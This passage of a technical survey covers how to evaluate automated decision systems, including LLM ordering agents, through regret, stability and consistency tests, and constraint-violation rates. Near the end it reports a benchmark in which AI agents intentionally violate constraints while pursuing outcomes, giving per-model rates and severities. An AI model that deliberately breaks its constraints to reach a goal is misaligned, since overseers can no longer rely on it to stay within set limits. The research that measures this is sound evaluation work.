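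Here x*(ĉ) is the best plan for the predicted values, x*(c) is the best plan for the true ones, and f is the cost. The comparator is chosen using the true values, so this is regret in hindsight.

In one example, a system chooses between two items worth 2.5 and 3. Predictions of (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1, but the first leads the system to choose the better item, while the second leads it to choose the worse one, for a regret of 0.5. A prediction of (0.5, 3) has a squared error of 4 but no regret.

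Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model to reduce this regret directly. Most training methods calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. But a small step often does not change the regret at all. Suppose the depot's model A raises its estimated chance of a surge from 0.1% to 0.2%. Its expected log loss falls from 0.0701 to 0.0641, but the order stays at 100 and the regret stays at 402. The gradient of the regret is zero on both sides of the 0.33% threshold and undefined at the threshold, so following it would never raise the model's estimate.

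The same happens in every linear program, a problem whose costs and constraints are all linear. Its best plan is always at a corner of the set of permitted plans and jumps between corners as the predictions change. Mandi and colleagues describe several ways to deal with this, such as smoothing the problem, averaging over random perturbations, and replacing regret with a loss that has a useful gradient. Training can also be slow, because it may require solving an optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data.

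### When ordinary prediction fails

A tutorial by Liu (2026), also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes the conditions under which training for accuracy leads to poor decisions. One is that the model is too simple to represent the truth. Liu's example is a choice between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions, x. The second road is better when x is above about 1. The best-fitting straight line puts this threshold at 4, while a line that fits the data much less well puts it in the right place. The true cost follows a curve that no straight line can fit everywhere, so it helps to choose a line that is accurate near the threshold, even if it is less accurate elsewhere.

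Another condition is that the model predicts the wrong quantity. If costs are linear in the unknown values, and those values do not affect which plans are feasible, the solver needs only the average of each value. The depot's costs are not linear in demand. Average demand is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 300 = 102, and a depot that ordered 102 every evening would pay about 596 a day. A perfect forecast of the average would therefore have a regret of 398 against the best feasible order. The right target is the 300/301 quantile, the level that demand stays at or below on about 99.67% of days, which is 300 units at the depot. Liu cites work showing that, for some problems with several products, no single set of predicted values leads to the best decision, so the solver needs the whole distribution.

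Liu notes that a model that can represent the truth tends to learn faster when trained for accuracy than when trained to minimize regret, because regret discards much of the information in the data.

The comparator also affects how to read the training score. For linear costs, Liu proves that expected hindsight regret is the loss from a poor prediction plus a remainder that even the best prediction leaves. Of the depot's 600, 402 comes from poor prediction and 198 is the remainder. A developer who doesn't know about the remainder might see training stall at 198 and conclude that the model has failed to learn.

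Liu also applies the idea to collecting data. If every plausible estimate leads to the same decision, more data cannot improve that decision. Once the depot is confident that the surge rate is between 0.5% and 2%, it can stop refining the estimate, even though a more precise one would improve the likelihood.

### How prediction error and regret gradients are related

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, derive an explicit formula for the gradient of regret in problems where the best plan changes smoothly:

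gradient = P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹.

H describes the curvature of the known part of the cost, and J lists the constraints that currently restrict the plan. For squared error, the gradient is the prediction error, ĉ − c, up to a constant factor. Multiplying by P removes the parts of the error that cannot change the plan and rescales the rest, giving more weight to directions in which the cost is flatter.

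For example, suppose a manager must divide exactly 100 hours between two tasks, giving them z₁ and z₂ hours at a cost of z₁²/2 + z₂²/2 + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂. If the model overestimates c₁ by 3 and c₂ by 1, the squared-error gradient is proportional to (3, 1) and the regret gradient is (1, −1). The average overestimate of 2 doesn't affect the regret gradient because it raises the estimated cost of every division by the same amount, so only the difference between the two errors changes how the manager divides the hours.

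The formula requires the known cost to be curved in every direction, and it holds only while small changes in the prediction leave the same constraints binding. Linear programs have no curvature, so Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic term. Because the gradient can still be weak, they may also put back some of the error that the projection removed. For linear programs, their method therefore follows an approximation of regret.

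The projection method still worked well in experiments. One task was to find the cheapest path through a grid using a linear model of the costs, with regret measured as a percentage of the cost of the best paths. When the true costs were mildly nonlinear, regret was 0.14% with squared-error training and 0.10% with the projection method. When they were strongly nonlinear, it was 15.4% and 4.2%. The gap widened as the linear model became a worse fit, as one would expect from Liu's account. SPO+, an older substitute loss, had regret of 4.4%, which is too close to 4.2% to distinguish over five runs. The projection method had a clearer lead in choosing items for a knapsack, where its regret was about 0.44%, compared with 0.76% for SPO+ and 2.3% for squared error.

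The advantage of the decision-focused methods depended on the decision staying the same. When Lee and colleagues swapped the start and destination after training, regret rose sharply for these methods, and the squared-error model held up best. The same was true when they changed a portfolio problem to allow bets on falling prices, though not when they reduced the knapsack's capacity. Training a model to minimize regret on one decision can leave it inaccurate about quantities that matter only to a later decision.

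### Exact comparators in small worlds

If a problem is small enough, a solver can check every possibility to find the best policy for an agent with the same information as the one being tested. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses this approach to test language-model agents in 60 short stories. In each story, the agent can read records about the past and then travel back once to change something. Under the "lock" rule, whatever the agent has read must remain true, so reading a record can prevent the change it needs to make.

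In one story, a dance can go ahead only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van, and there is a 70% chance that nobody did. An agent that goes back and loads it is certain to succeed if it has also read a notice about where the dancers should meet. But if the agent first looks at a photograph taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that it will see the head left behind and no longer be able to load it. Looking at the photograph therefore reduces the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

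Zhang's solver uses expectimax, which works back from the end of the story, averaging over what chance decides and taking the best option wherever the agent decides. Each step then has a regret of

V*(o) − Q(o, a),

where V*(o) is the best possible chance of success given the records read so far, o, and Q(o, a) is the chance if the agent takes action a and plays perfectly afterwards. Looking at the photograph has a regret of 0.70. That is true even if the photograph happens to show that the head was loaded and the agent succeeds, so good luck does not hide a bad decision.

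The results below are for the 30 stories in which the agent should leave one record, the trap, unread.

| Agent | Read the trap | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |
| Best policy | 0% | 91% |

Regret also showed where the losses arose. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet incurred almost no regret when reading was harmless, and under the lock rule at least 97% of their regret came from the reading steps. A short reminder attached to every record cut their rate of reading the trap to between 1% and 6%. These rates are specific to the test, because the stories are small and invented, and just rewording the rule raised Sonnet's rate by 21 percentage points.

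*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) also reports tests against a known optimal policy in small Markov decision processes. Over five steps, a fine-tuned model earned about 3% less than the optimum when its prompt included two example runs of the optimal policy. With examples of random behaviour, the gap stayed around 20%. The better result therefore depended on already having the optimal policy, which would usually make the model unnecessary.

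### A reference planner

Ordinary conversation has too many possibilities for an exact solver. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Ta, Nguyen and colleagues introduce RegretBench, which tests how well assistants clarify ambiguous requests. Each request has several possible meanings, one of which a simulated user has in mind. The assistant's reward is 1 for identifying that meaning, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the assistant's reward.

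Assistants with similar success rates on the benchmark can have different regrets. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning in 79.5% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 79.3%, but Llama 4 Scout's regret was 0.557 and GPT-4.1's was 0.337, because Llama 4 Scout asked more questions and incurred higher penalties. K2-Think V2 succeeded in 74.5% of conversations and had a regret of 5.23, most of it from the penalty for long messages, so a user who does not mind waiting would rank it much higher.

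Ta and colleagues call the result "benchmark-relative". The comparator is unusual because the planner works from the benchmark's list of possible meanings and useful questions, which the assistants never see. An assistant that did as well as anyone could from the user's words alone might therefore still have substantial regret. Adding each assistant's reward and regret gives the planner's own reward, which is about 0.996 for 15 of the 16 configurations in the main test. Because regret is this nearly constant number minus the assistant's reward, it ranks the assistants almost exactly as reward does.

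The planner is more useful for setting a scale. Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, so a score of 0 matches the planner and a score of 1 matches the best immediate answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 0.56, which means it gained a little under half of the available benefit from asking questions. K2-Think V2 scored 8.75, so under these charges it would have done far better to answer immediately.

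### Likelihood in place of reward

Some planners have no reward function from which to calculate regret, and others have one whose values are hard to compare between situations. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) gives an example with a simulated car. In one scene, the car predicts that a stopped truck will move off, changes lane and collides. In another, it swerves sharply to avoid nearby traffic. The reward-based regret is 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, so the swerve appears slightly worse.

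They replace reward with the probability that the planner itself would give each action once it knew what the other road users did:

regret = P(most probable action) − P(action taken).

For a planner that has a reward function, P is proportional to e raised to the reward. For a generative planner, P is the model's own probability. Regret becomes 0.56 in the crash scene and 0.34 in the swerve scene.

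This brings likelihood back into a measure of how well a system acts, but the probability is now that of the planner's own actions, given what everyone else turned out to do. The measure can detect only choices that the planner itself would reject with better information. If the planner still gives a dangerous path the highest probability in hindsight, its regret for taking that path is zero.

Regret computed from probabilities also depends on the number of good paths. If there is one good path and the car crashes instead, the regret is close to 1. If there are 100 equally good paths, each has a probability of about 0.01, so the same crash has a regret of about 0.01. A crash can therefore count for less when the car had more ways to avoid it.

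Nakamura and colleagues used the measure to find serious prediction failures in 96 simulated driving scenes. The 20 scenes with the highest probability-based regret included 19 of the 20 with the highest reward-based regret, so changing the scale made little difference to the selection. Ranking the scenes by the displacement error of the predictions gave a list with only 35% overlap. In one scene the error was large because the model kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but these wrong predictions did not affect the autonomous car.

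They then retrained the prediction model on different sets of scenes and measured the cost of collisions in new simulations.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Training on high-regret scenes reduced collisions about twice as much as training on random ones. But average regret was the same for both sets, so it did not reflect the larger reduction in collisions, even though regret had been used to select the high-regret scenes. These results come from only three held-out scenes, chosen for their high regret, and three training runs per set.

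### When no optimum is computable

An evaluator who only wants to compare two policies does not need to know the optimum. If both regrets use the same reference cost, that cost cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses this fact to report each method's regret relative to a method that chooses at random. In an environment that responds to the policy's actions, however, standard regret does not use the same reference cost for both policies, because the comparator's cost depends on each policy's own history, as in the supplier example.

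Hindsight regret is an upper bound on regret against the best feasible policy, because a planner who knows the future always does at least as well as that policy. A system with small hindsight regret must therefore be close to the best achievable performance. A large value is harder to interpret, since even the best feasible policy has a hindsight regret of 198 at the depot.

A solver that runs out of time can also bound the regret, because it usually reports the cost of the best plan it has found and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If a policy costs 600, the best plan found costs 250 and the lower bound is 150, the regret is between 350 and 450. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how agents ask people for information, uses such intervals when its solver cannot prove that a plan is optimal.

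For larger operations, the most practical comparator is often a simple rule that people already trust. Dai and colleagues suggest that classic stock policies can serve as baselines for evaluating learned ones. For example, the base-stock policy orders enough each evening to bring stock up to a fixed level. Regret against such a rule is negative when the new system costs less than the rule would have, but it does not measure how much further the cost could fall.

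## Stability and how to test for it

A policy can have low regret over a short trial while the swings in its stock are slowly growing. A measure of stability should catch this, but researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Disturbances die out or stay bounded. A system is asymptotically stable if it returns to its target once a disturbance is over. It is bounded-input stable if disturbances below some fixed size can only cause deviations below some fixed size.
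- Variation does not grow along a chain. In supply chains the usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of the orders a company places divided by the variance of the orders it receives. Traffic researchers speak of string stability, which a line of cars has if a slowdown by the first car shrinks as it passes back along the line.
- Behaviour is consistent. The system does much the same thing when someone repeats a run or rewords the input.

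Dai and colleagues mainly mean the first property. They want systems that "remain stable under feedback and delay" and ask for evaluation over long horizons, though they give no formula. They treat a rising bullwhip ratio as a warning sign. They also object to inconsistent outputs, but mostly because these make failures hard to diagnose.

### A depot that overcorrects

Suppose unsold stock at the depot now carries over, unmet demand waits, and each order takes an extra day to arrive. The supplier takes back any surplus, so an order can be negative. The depot aims for a fixed stock level, and e(t) is the shortfall below that level on evening t. Each evening the depot orders the usual 100 units plus k times the shortfall. With ordinary demand, the shortfall then follows

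e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−1).

A surge leaves a shortfall of 200. The table shows what happens next under two rules (negative numbers are surpluses).

| Evenings after the surge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.95 | 200 | 200 | 10 | −180 | 162 | −144 |
| k = 1.05 | 200 | 200 | −10 | −220 | 241 | −264 |

Both rules overshoot because the depot orders the missing units twice. The day after the surge, it still has a shortfall of 200 and orders the extra units again, although the first lot is already on its way. The two rules differ little at first, with orders of 290 and 310 on the evening of the surge, but after 100 days the swing has shrunk to about 8% of its original size with k = 0.95 and grown about elevenfold with k = 1.05.

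A ten-day test barely separates the two rules. There is a 90% chance that it contains no surge, in which case both rules keep the stock exactly on target. If an evaluator caused a surge on purpose, the swing after ten days would be 77% of its original size under one rule and 128% under the other, which is easy to see in a simulation with no other variation in demand. But if ordinary demand also varied, with a standard deviation of 20 units, an estimate of k from those ten days would have a standard error of about 0.04. Each rule is only 0.05 away from k = 1, where stability ends, so the evaluator could not reliably tell whether either rule was stable.

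The depot could avoid the problem by subtracting the extra units already on their way before it places each order. The rule would then be stable for any k between 0 and 2, and with k = 1 the shortfall would disappear in two days.

### Eigenvalues and Lyapunov functions

An evaluator who knows the rule does not need a trial. The depot's state consists of its two latest shortfalls, and each day multiplies that pair by the matrix with rows (1, −k) and (1, 0). The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns. Here they are the solutions of

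λ² − λ + k = 0.

Every disturbance dies out if all the eigenvalues have a size below 1, and not otherwise. There are three cases:

- If k is above 1/4, the eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers of size √k, which is below 1 only if k is below 1. Complex eigenvalues mean that the stock swings, about once every six days when k is close to 1 and more slowly when k is smaller.
- If k is above 0 but no more than 1/4, both eigenvalues are between 0 and 1, and the stock returns to its target without repeated swings.
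- If k is 0 or negative, one eigenvalue is at least 1, and the shortfall never goes away.

The rule is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 1. When k is exactly 1, a swing continues forever at the same size, and small disturbances in step with it would make it grow without limit.

For a nonlinear system, eigenvalues describe only small deviations from the target. The depot becomes nonlinear if the supplier stops accepting returns, because orders then cannot fall below zero. With k = 1.05, this limit stops the swings in stock from growing, and the stock settles into a lasting cycle of roughly 100 units either side of the target.

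A Lyapunov function can prove stability for disturbances of any size. It assigns a number V to every state, such that V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the depot with returns, one such function is

V(t) = e(t)² − e(t) × e(t−1) + k × e(t−1)².

Substituting the ordering rule gives V(t+1) = k × V(t). For k between 1/4 and 1, V is positive away from the target and shrinks by a constant percentage each day, which proves that the swings die out. V falls by 5% a day when k = 0.95 and rises by 5% a day when k = 1.05.

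This function was easy to find because the rule is linear. There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unstable.

### When a neural network sets the orders

A candidate function V must still be checked to confirm that it falls in every state. Testing 100 values of each variable takes 10,000 checks with two variables and a trillion with six, and V could still rise between the tested points.

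Exact methods use the fact that many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero, so the network is linear wherever the same units are active. A network with 100 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active units, or about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most of them in groups, but the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long on some networks. Dai and colleagues suggest searching for a counterexample with mixed-integer optimisation, a standard tool for problems that combine yes/no choices with continuous quantities.

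When a language model writes the orders, a proof of stability would have to cover every prompt the model might receive, so evaluators rely on records of how the system behaved.

### What a finite record can show

A record can suggest that a system is stable, but random variation may hide slow growth, as in the ten-day test. The record also covers only the disturbances that happened. Suppose the depot's customers start hoarding once the shortfall passes 300 units, and it takes surges on two successive days to push the shortfall that high. Years of records without such a pair would make the depot look stable and give no sign of the hoarding.

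A more informative test is to disturb the system on purpose and compare each swing with the one before. At the depot, each six-day cycle is about 14% smaller than the last with k = 0.95 and about 16% larger with k = 1.05. The test should include disturbances of several sizes, because a nonlinear system may recover from small ones but not from large ones.

For systems in operation, Dai and colleagues recommend tracking a rolling bullwhip ratio, swings in inventory, and how often the system hits its limits. They would plot these on control charts, which raise an alarm when a value leaves its normal range. An alarm would switch the system to a conservative base-stock rule, and if the problem persisted, a person would have to authorise further orders.

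The rolling ratio can mislead when demand is usually flat. Most 30-day periods at the depot contain no surge, so the variance of demand is zero and the ratio has no finite value. If the stock is still fluctuating after an earlier surge, the alarm would go off even under the stable rule. A longer window, or a limit on the variance of orders alone, would avoid this.

### Amplification in supply chains

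The bullwhip ratio can be high in a system whose disturbances all die out. For the depot, where demand is independent from day to day, the long-run ratio is

k(1 + k) / ((1 − k)(2 + k)).

This is 0.6 for k = 0.5 and 12.6 for k = 0.95. It reaches 1 at k of about 0.618, so for k between 0.618 and 1 the depot is stable in the first sense but passes more variation to its supplier than it receives from its customers.

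The standard experiment on this effect is the Beer Game. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each week they decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries take time, the players cannot communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, trace the game to Jay Forrester's work on industrial dynamics in the 1950s. In 1989 John Sterman found that players make the same mistake as the depot: they do not fully count goods they have ordered but not yet received. Later experimenters removed the usual commercial causes of the effect, such as batched orders and changing prices, and the effect still appeared.

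Joo and colleagues simulated a similar chain with an importer in place of the distributor. They first ran it with a rule fitted to Sterman's players and divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. The ratio was 0.75 for the retailer, 1.32 for the wholesaler, 2.48 for the importer and 3.76 for the factory. The definition above divides by the variance of the orders each company received, which would make the last three ratios about 1.8, 1.9 and 1.5.

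They then gave all four roles to language models, testing Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol on ten sequences of demand. In normal weather, the average ratio was below 1 at every company for all four models. The simple rule of ordering up to a fixed level had more amplification, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.19, but cost less than all four models. Terra's chain cost 4% more than the rule, Sol's 16%, Opus's 44% and Sonnet's 77%. The Opus and Sonnet chains cost more mainly because they held more stock.

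The results changed when the agents received a warning that a typhoon might close the importer's port. In runs where a second warning raised the risk and the port did close, Sonnet's ratio rose to 1.47 at the importer and 1.43 at the factory, while the other three models stayed below 1. A ratio above 1 can be reasonable here, since a benchmark rule that stocked up in proportion to the expected shortage had a ratio of 1.38 at the importer and still saved money in those runs. The Sonnet chain lost money, and averaged over all outcomes, the warning raised its cost by about 16%.

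Sonnet also took the least account of goods on their way. Relative to how strongly they responded to their stock levels, its agents counted at most 27% of those goods, compared with 34% for Sterman's players and 47% to 90% for the other models. With only four models, this association is only suggestive. The experiment does show that a test under normal conditions would have missed the problem.

### String stability on the road

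Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance or time gap behind the car in front. Each car can be stable on its own, settling down again behind a steady leader, while a line of them amplifies every slowdown. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give conditions for both properties. For small deviations from steady driving, a car's acceleration is approximately

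a × (extra gap) + b × (own extra speed) + c × (extra speed of the car in front).

A single car is stable if a is positive and b is negative. A line of identical cars also needs b² − c² to be at least 2a. In one simple model, this means the time gap must be at least twice the time the car takes to adjust its speed.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted equations of this kind, with an added sensor delay, to each car's behaviour. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. For one car at its shortest distance, the fitted values give b² − c² of about 0.031 and 2a of 0.104, leaving out the delay.

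They then drove seven of these cars in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, and the driver had to take over.

A drop of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. With a single follower, the same growth would turn 6 mph into 7.4 mph, which is easy to overlook. Small errors in a model matter because they also compound from car to car. The fitted equations predicted a final drop of 21 mph, or growth of about 20% per car, so they missed the point at which the cruise control switched off.

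Tests with a short line of cars can also miss string instability. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, which found that its adaptive cruise control was string unstable. In simulations based on the data, moderately long lines of cars could still damp some disturbances.

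Korbmacher and colleagues review later tests, which mostly agree. Five cars tested in Sweden took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and showed clear signs of string instability, and a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary found the same. On public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe when speeds fluctuated. They conclude that the commercial systems then on sale were not string stable because manufacturers had prioritized smooth, comfortable driving.

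Other designs do better. In a 2014 test, four cars were string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control but string stable when they could also communicate with each other. In a 2023 trial, 100 cars with specially designed controllers drove in ordinary traffic, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning reduced stop-and-go waves.

Even a controller designed with a Lyapunov function may need a separate check for string stability. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations of such a controller on a standard aggressive driving pattern. Disturbances grew along the line of vehicles when the time gap was 0.2 seconds, but not when it was longer than 0.4 seconds.

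### Consistency across repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs of the same operation can have very different costs. In their first Beer Game study (2025), Long and colleagues reported costs up to 67% below those of student teams. But when they repeated runs under identical conditions, the standard deviation of total cost was between 13% and 46% of the mean, depending on the model. A cap on each agent's budget reduced the standard deviation for the least consistent model, Llama 4 Maverick, from 46% to 37% of the mean.

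The follow-up by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, reports the results of 30 identical 25-week runs of each of these setups.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
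| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues introduce the term "agent bullwhip" for differences between runs that grow along the supply chain or over time. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. This happened even when customer demand was constant at 4 units a week, so the variation must have come from the agents.

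Differences between runs can grow over time even if the system is stable, because all the runs start from the same state and any randomness in the agents' behavior makes them diverge at first. Suppose the depot uses k = 0.95 and each order contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The standard deviation of the shortfall between runs rises to about 3.7 units and then levels off. With k = 1.05, it keeps growing. A record of 25 weeks might not be long enough to distinguish the two patterns in a real chain.

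The depot example may also explain why a common remedy failed. Long and colleagues had the model answer each prompt 10 or 100 times and used the most frequent order, but this did not reduce the variation between runs. They attribute this to the model's lack of a sound ordering policy, which more samples do not fix. Voting still leaves some differences between runs, and a chain that amplifies differences can make small ones large. With k = 1.05, a swing that starts as a one-unit difference between two runs grows to about 11 units after 100 days.

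Further training was more effective, halving the relative variation between runs and cutting the average cost by 40%. The model played simulated games with varied demand, and the training reinforced orders that led to lower costs than in other runs. When each company's model trained separately on that company's costs, the variation fell only slightly and extreme orders remained.

Joo and colleagues tested newer models than these but asked for each decision only once, so their results do not show whether the newer models are more consistent.

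### Consistency when the wording changes

An agent can give the same answer every time to one prompt and a different answer when someone rewords it. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, measured this for eleven language models, using 16 prompts from each of six collections, most of them factual questions. They changed the politeness, added irregular spacing or punctuation, and restructured sentences, while aiming to keep the meaning the same. For each prompt and each property of the response, the instability score is

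√(average of Δ² over all the rewordings),

where Δ is the change from the response to the original prompt, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If one rewording in nine changes the property by 0.3 and the others change nothing, the score is 0.1.

The properties included the wording and meaning of the answer, the model's confidence and, where available, its internal activity. No model was equally stable on all of them, and the ranking of models could reverse between collections of questions. The wording and meaning of answers changed most. The results are hard to apply to agents because a correct answer in different words counts as a change. At the depot, an evaluator would instead compare the orders. An agent that orders 300 when the records are in one format and 100 in another is seriously inconsistent, even if its explanations sound similar.

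Rabanser and colleagues studied agents directly, using fourteen models. They scored consistency over repeated runs separately from robustness to reworded instructions. The agents handled technical faults, such as server crashes, better than rewording.

Average success rates can hide differences in stability. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have the same average, but the second succeeds five times in a row at a given task only 33% of the time. The first agent's failures are easier to plan around, because a few trials show which tasks it fails.

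A system can be consistent and still perform badly or be unstable in the first sense. In the original example, always ordering 100 is consistent but costs more than always ordering 300. A depot with k = 1.05 that follows its rule exactly will repeat the same growing swing in every run with the same demand.

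## Constraint-violation rates and how many trials they need

A depot whose stock swings more and more widely will eventually overfill its storeroom or leave customers short. A violation rate measures how often a system breaks such limits. It requires a denominator and a rule for what counts as a breach, but not a comparator, as regret does. The choice of denominator or rule can change which system looks better.

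### Choosing what to count

In the original depot example, always ordering 100 has three quite different violation rates, depending on whether the evaluator counts steps (here, days), runs or units of exposure:

| What the evaluator counts | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 1% |
| 30-day runs with at least one shortage | 26% |
| Units demanded that the depot could not supply | 2% |

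If each step has a violation probability p and steps are independent, the share of H-step runs with at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^H. The formula fails when violations cluster. If surges always lasted two days but still covered 1% of days, about 14% of 30-day runs would include one, while the formula gives 26%.

A raw count of violations mostly reflects the size of the operation. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the number per mile fell.

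A simple violation rate also counts small and large breaches equally. A depot that always orders 299 units runs short on 1% of days, the same as one that always orders 100, but its shortage on those days is one unit instead of 200. Ordering 299 costs about 200 a day on average, compared with 600 for ordering 100.

Weighting violations by severity can change how systems rank. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) scored agents' runs from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. Of the 12 models, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate, 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity, 1.68. GPT-5.5 had a higher violation rate, 21.2%, but a lower average severity, 0.71. Much of Llama's average must come from runs that scored below 3, which include negligence and mistakes the agent corrected.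 Whether to count those runs depends on what the evaluator wants to prevent.

### Hard limits, chance limits and average limits

Let x be the amount by which a system exceeds its limit at a given step, with negative values when it stays below. Three kinds of constraint are common:

- A hard constraint requires x ≤ 0 at every step of every run.
- A chance constraint allows breaches with a small probability δ, so P(x > 0) ≤ δ.
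- A limit on average cost requires only E[x] ≤ 0.

Suppose the depot's storeroom holds 300 units and its stock alternates daily between 310 and 290. The deviations from the limit average zero, so the depot meets a 300-unit limit on average stock but exceeds the storeroom's capacity on half of all days.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging only the excess, max(x, 0). Spare room on one day then no longer cancels an overflow on another, and the depot averages 5 units over the limit. Plain averages make sense for quantities that offset each other, such as a monthly fuel budget. Researchers who train policies under constraints often limit expected total cost because such limits are easier to optimise, so a policy can satisfy its training constraint and still often break the underlying limit.

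How strict a chance constraint is depends heavily on the period it covers. Always ordering 100 is acceptable if the depot must avoid shortages with 99% probability each day. But if it must avoid them with 99% probability over a whole 30-day run, the daily shortage rate has to be below about 0.034%, and always ordering 100 leads to shortages far too often.

A single breach shows that a system can violate a hard constraint, but no number of trials without a breach can prove that it never will. That proof has to come from the design, such as software that rejects any order above a cap. Trials can then check whether the cap works as intended.

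### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has a probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true violation rate were above the bound, the full set of trials would pass without a violation less than 5% of the time.

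If the record contains k violations, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the same idea. It is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer violations falls to 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation |
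|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

At the depot, ordering 100 is justified if surges happen on fewer than one day in 301. Showing this from a record with no surges would take 901 days, or about two and a half years.

A test like this can easily reject a system that is good enough. If the true violation rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the chance of 2,995 clean trials is only 22%. Even at a rate of 0.01%, about one system in four would fail. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs either a much safer system or a longer test that allows a few violations. Making rare failures more common in simulation can also reduce the number of runs needed.

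### Road deaths and robotaxis

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

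Robotaxis have now driven about that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total through March at just over 220 million. At the pace between those two totals, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

The 275 million miles are enough only if they contain no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. The safety researcher Phil Koopman criticises the industry in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* for declaring victory before it has statistical confidence about deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

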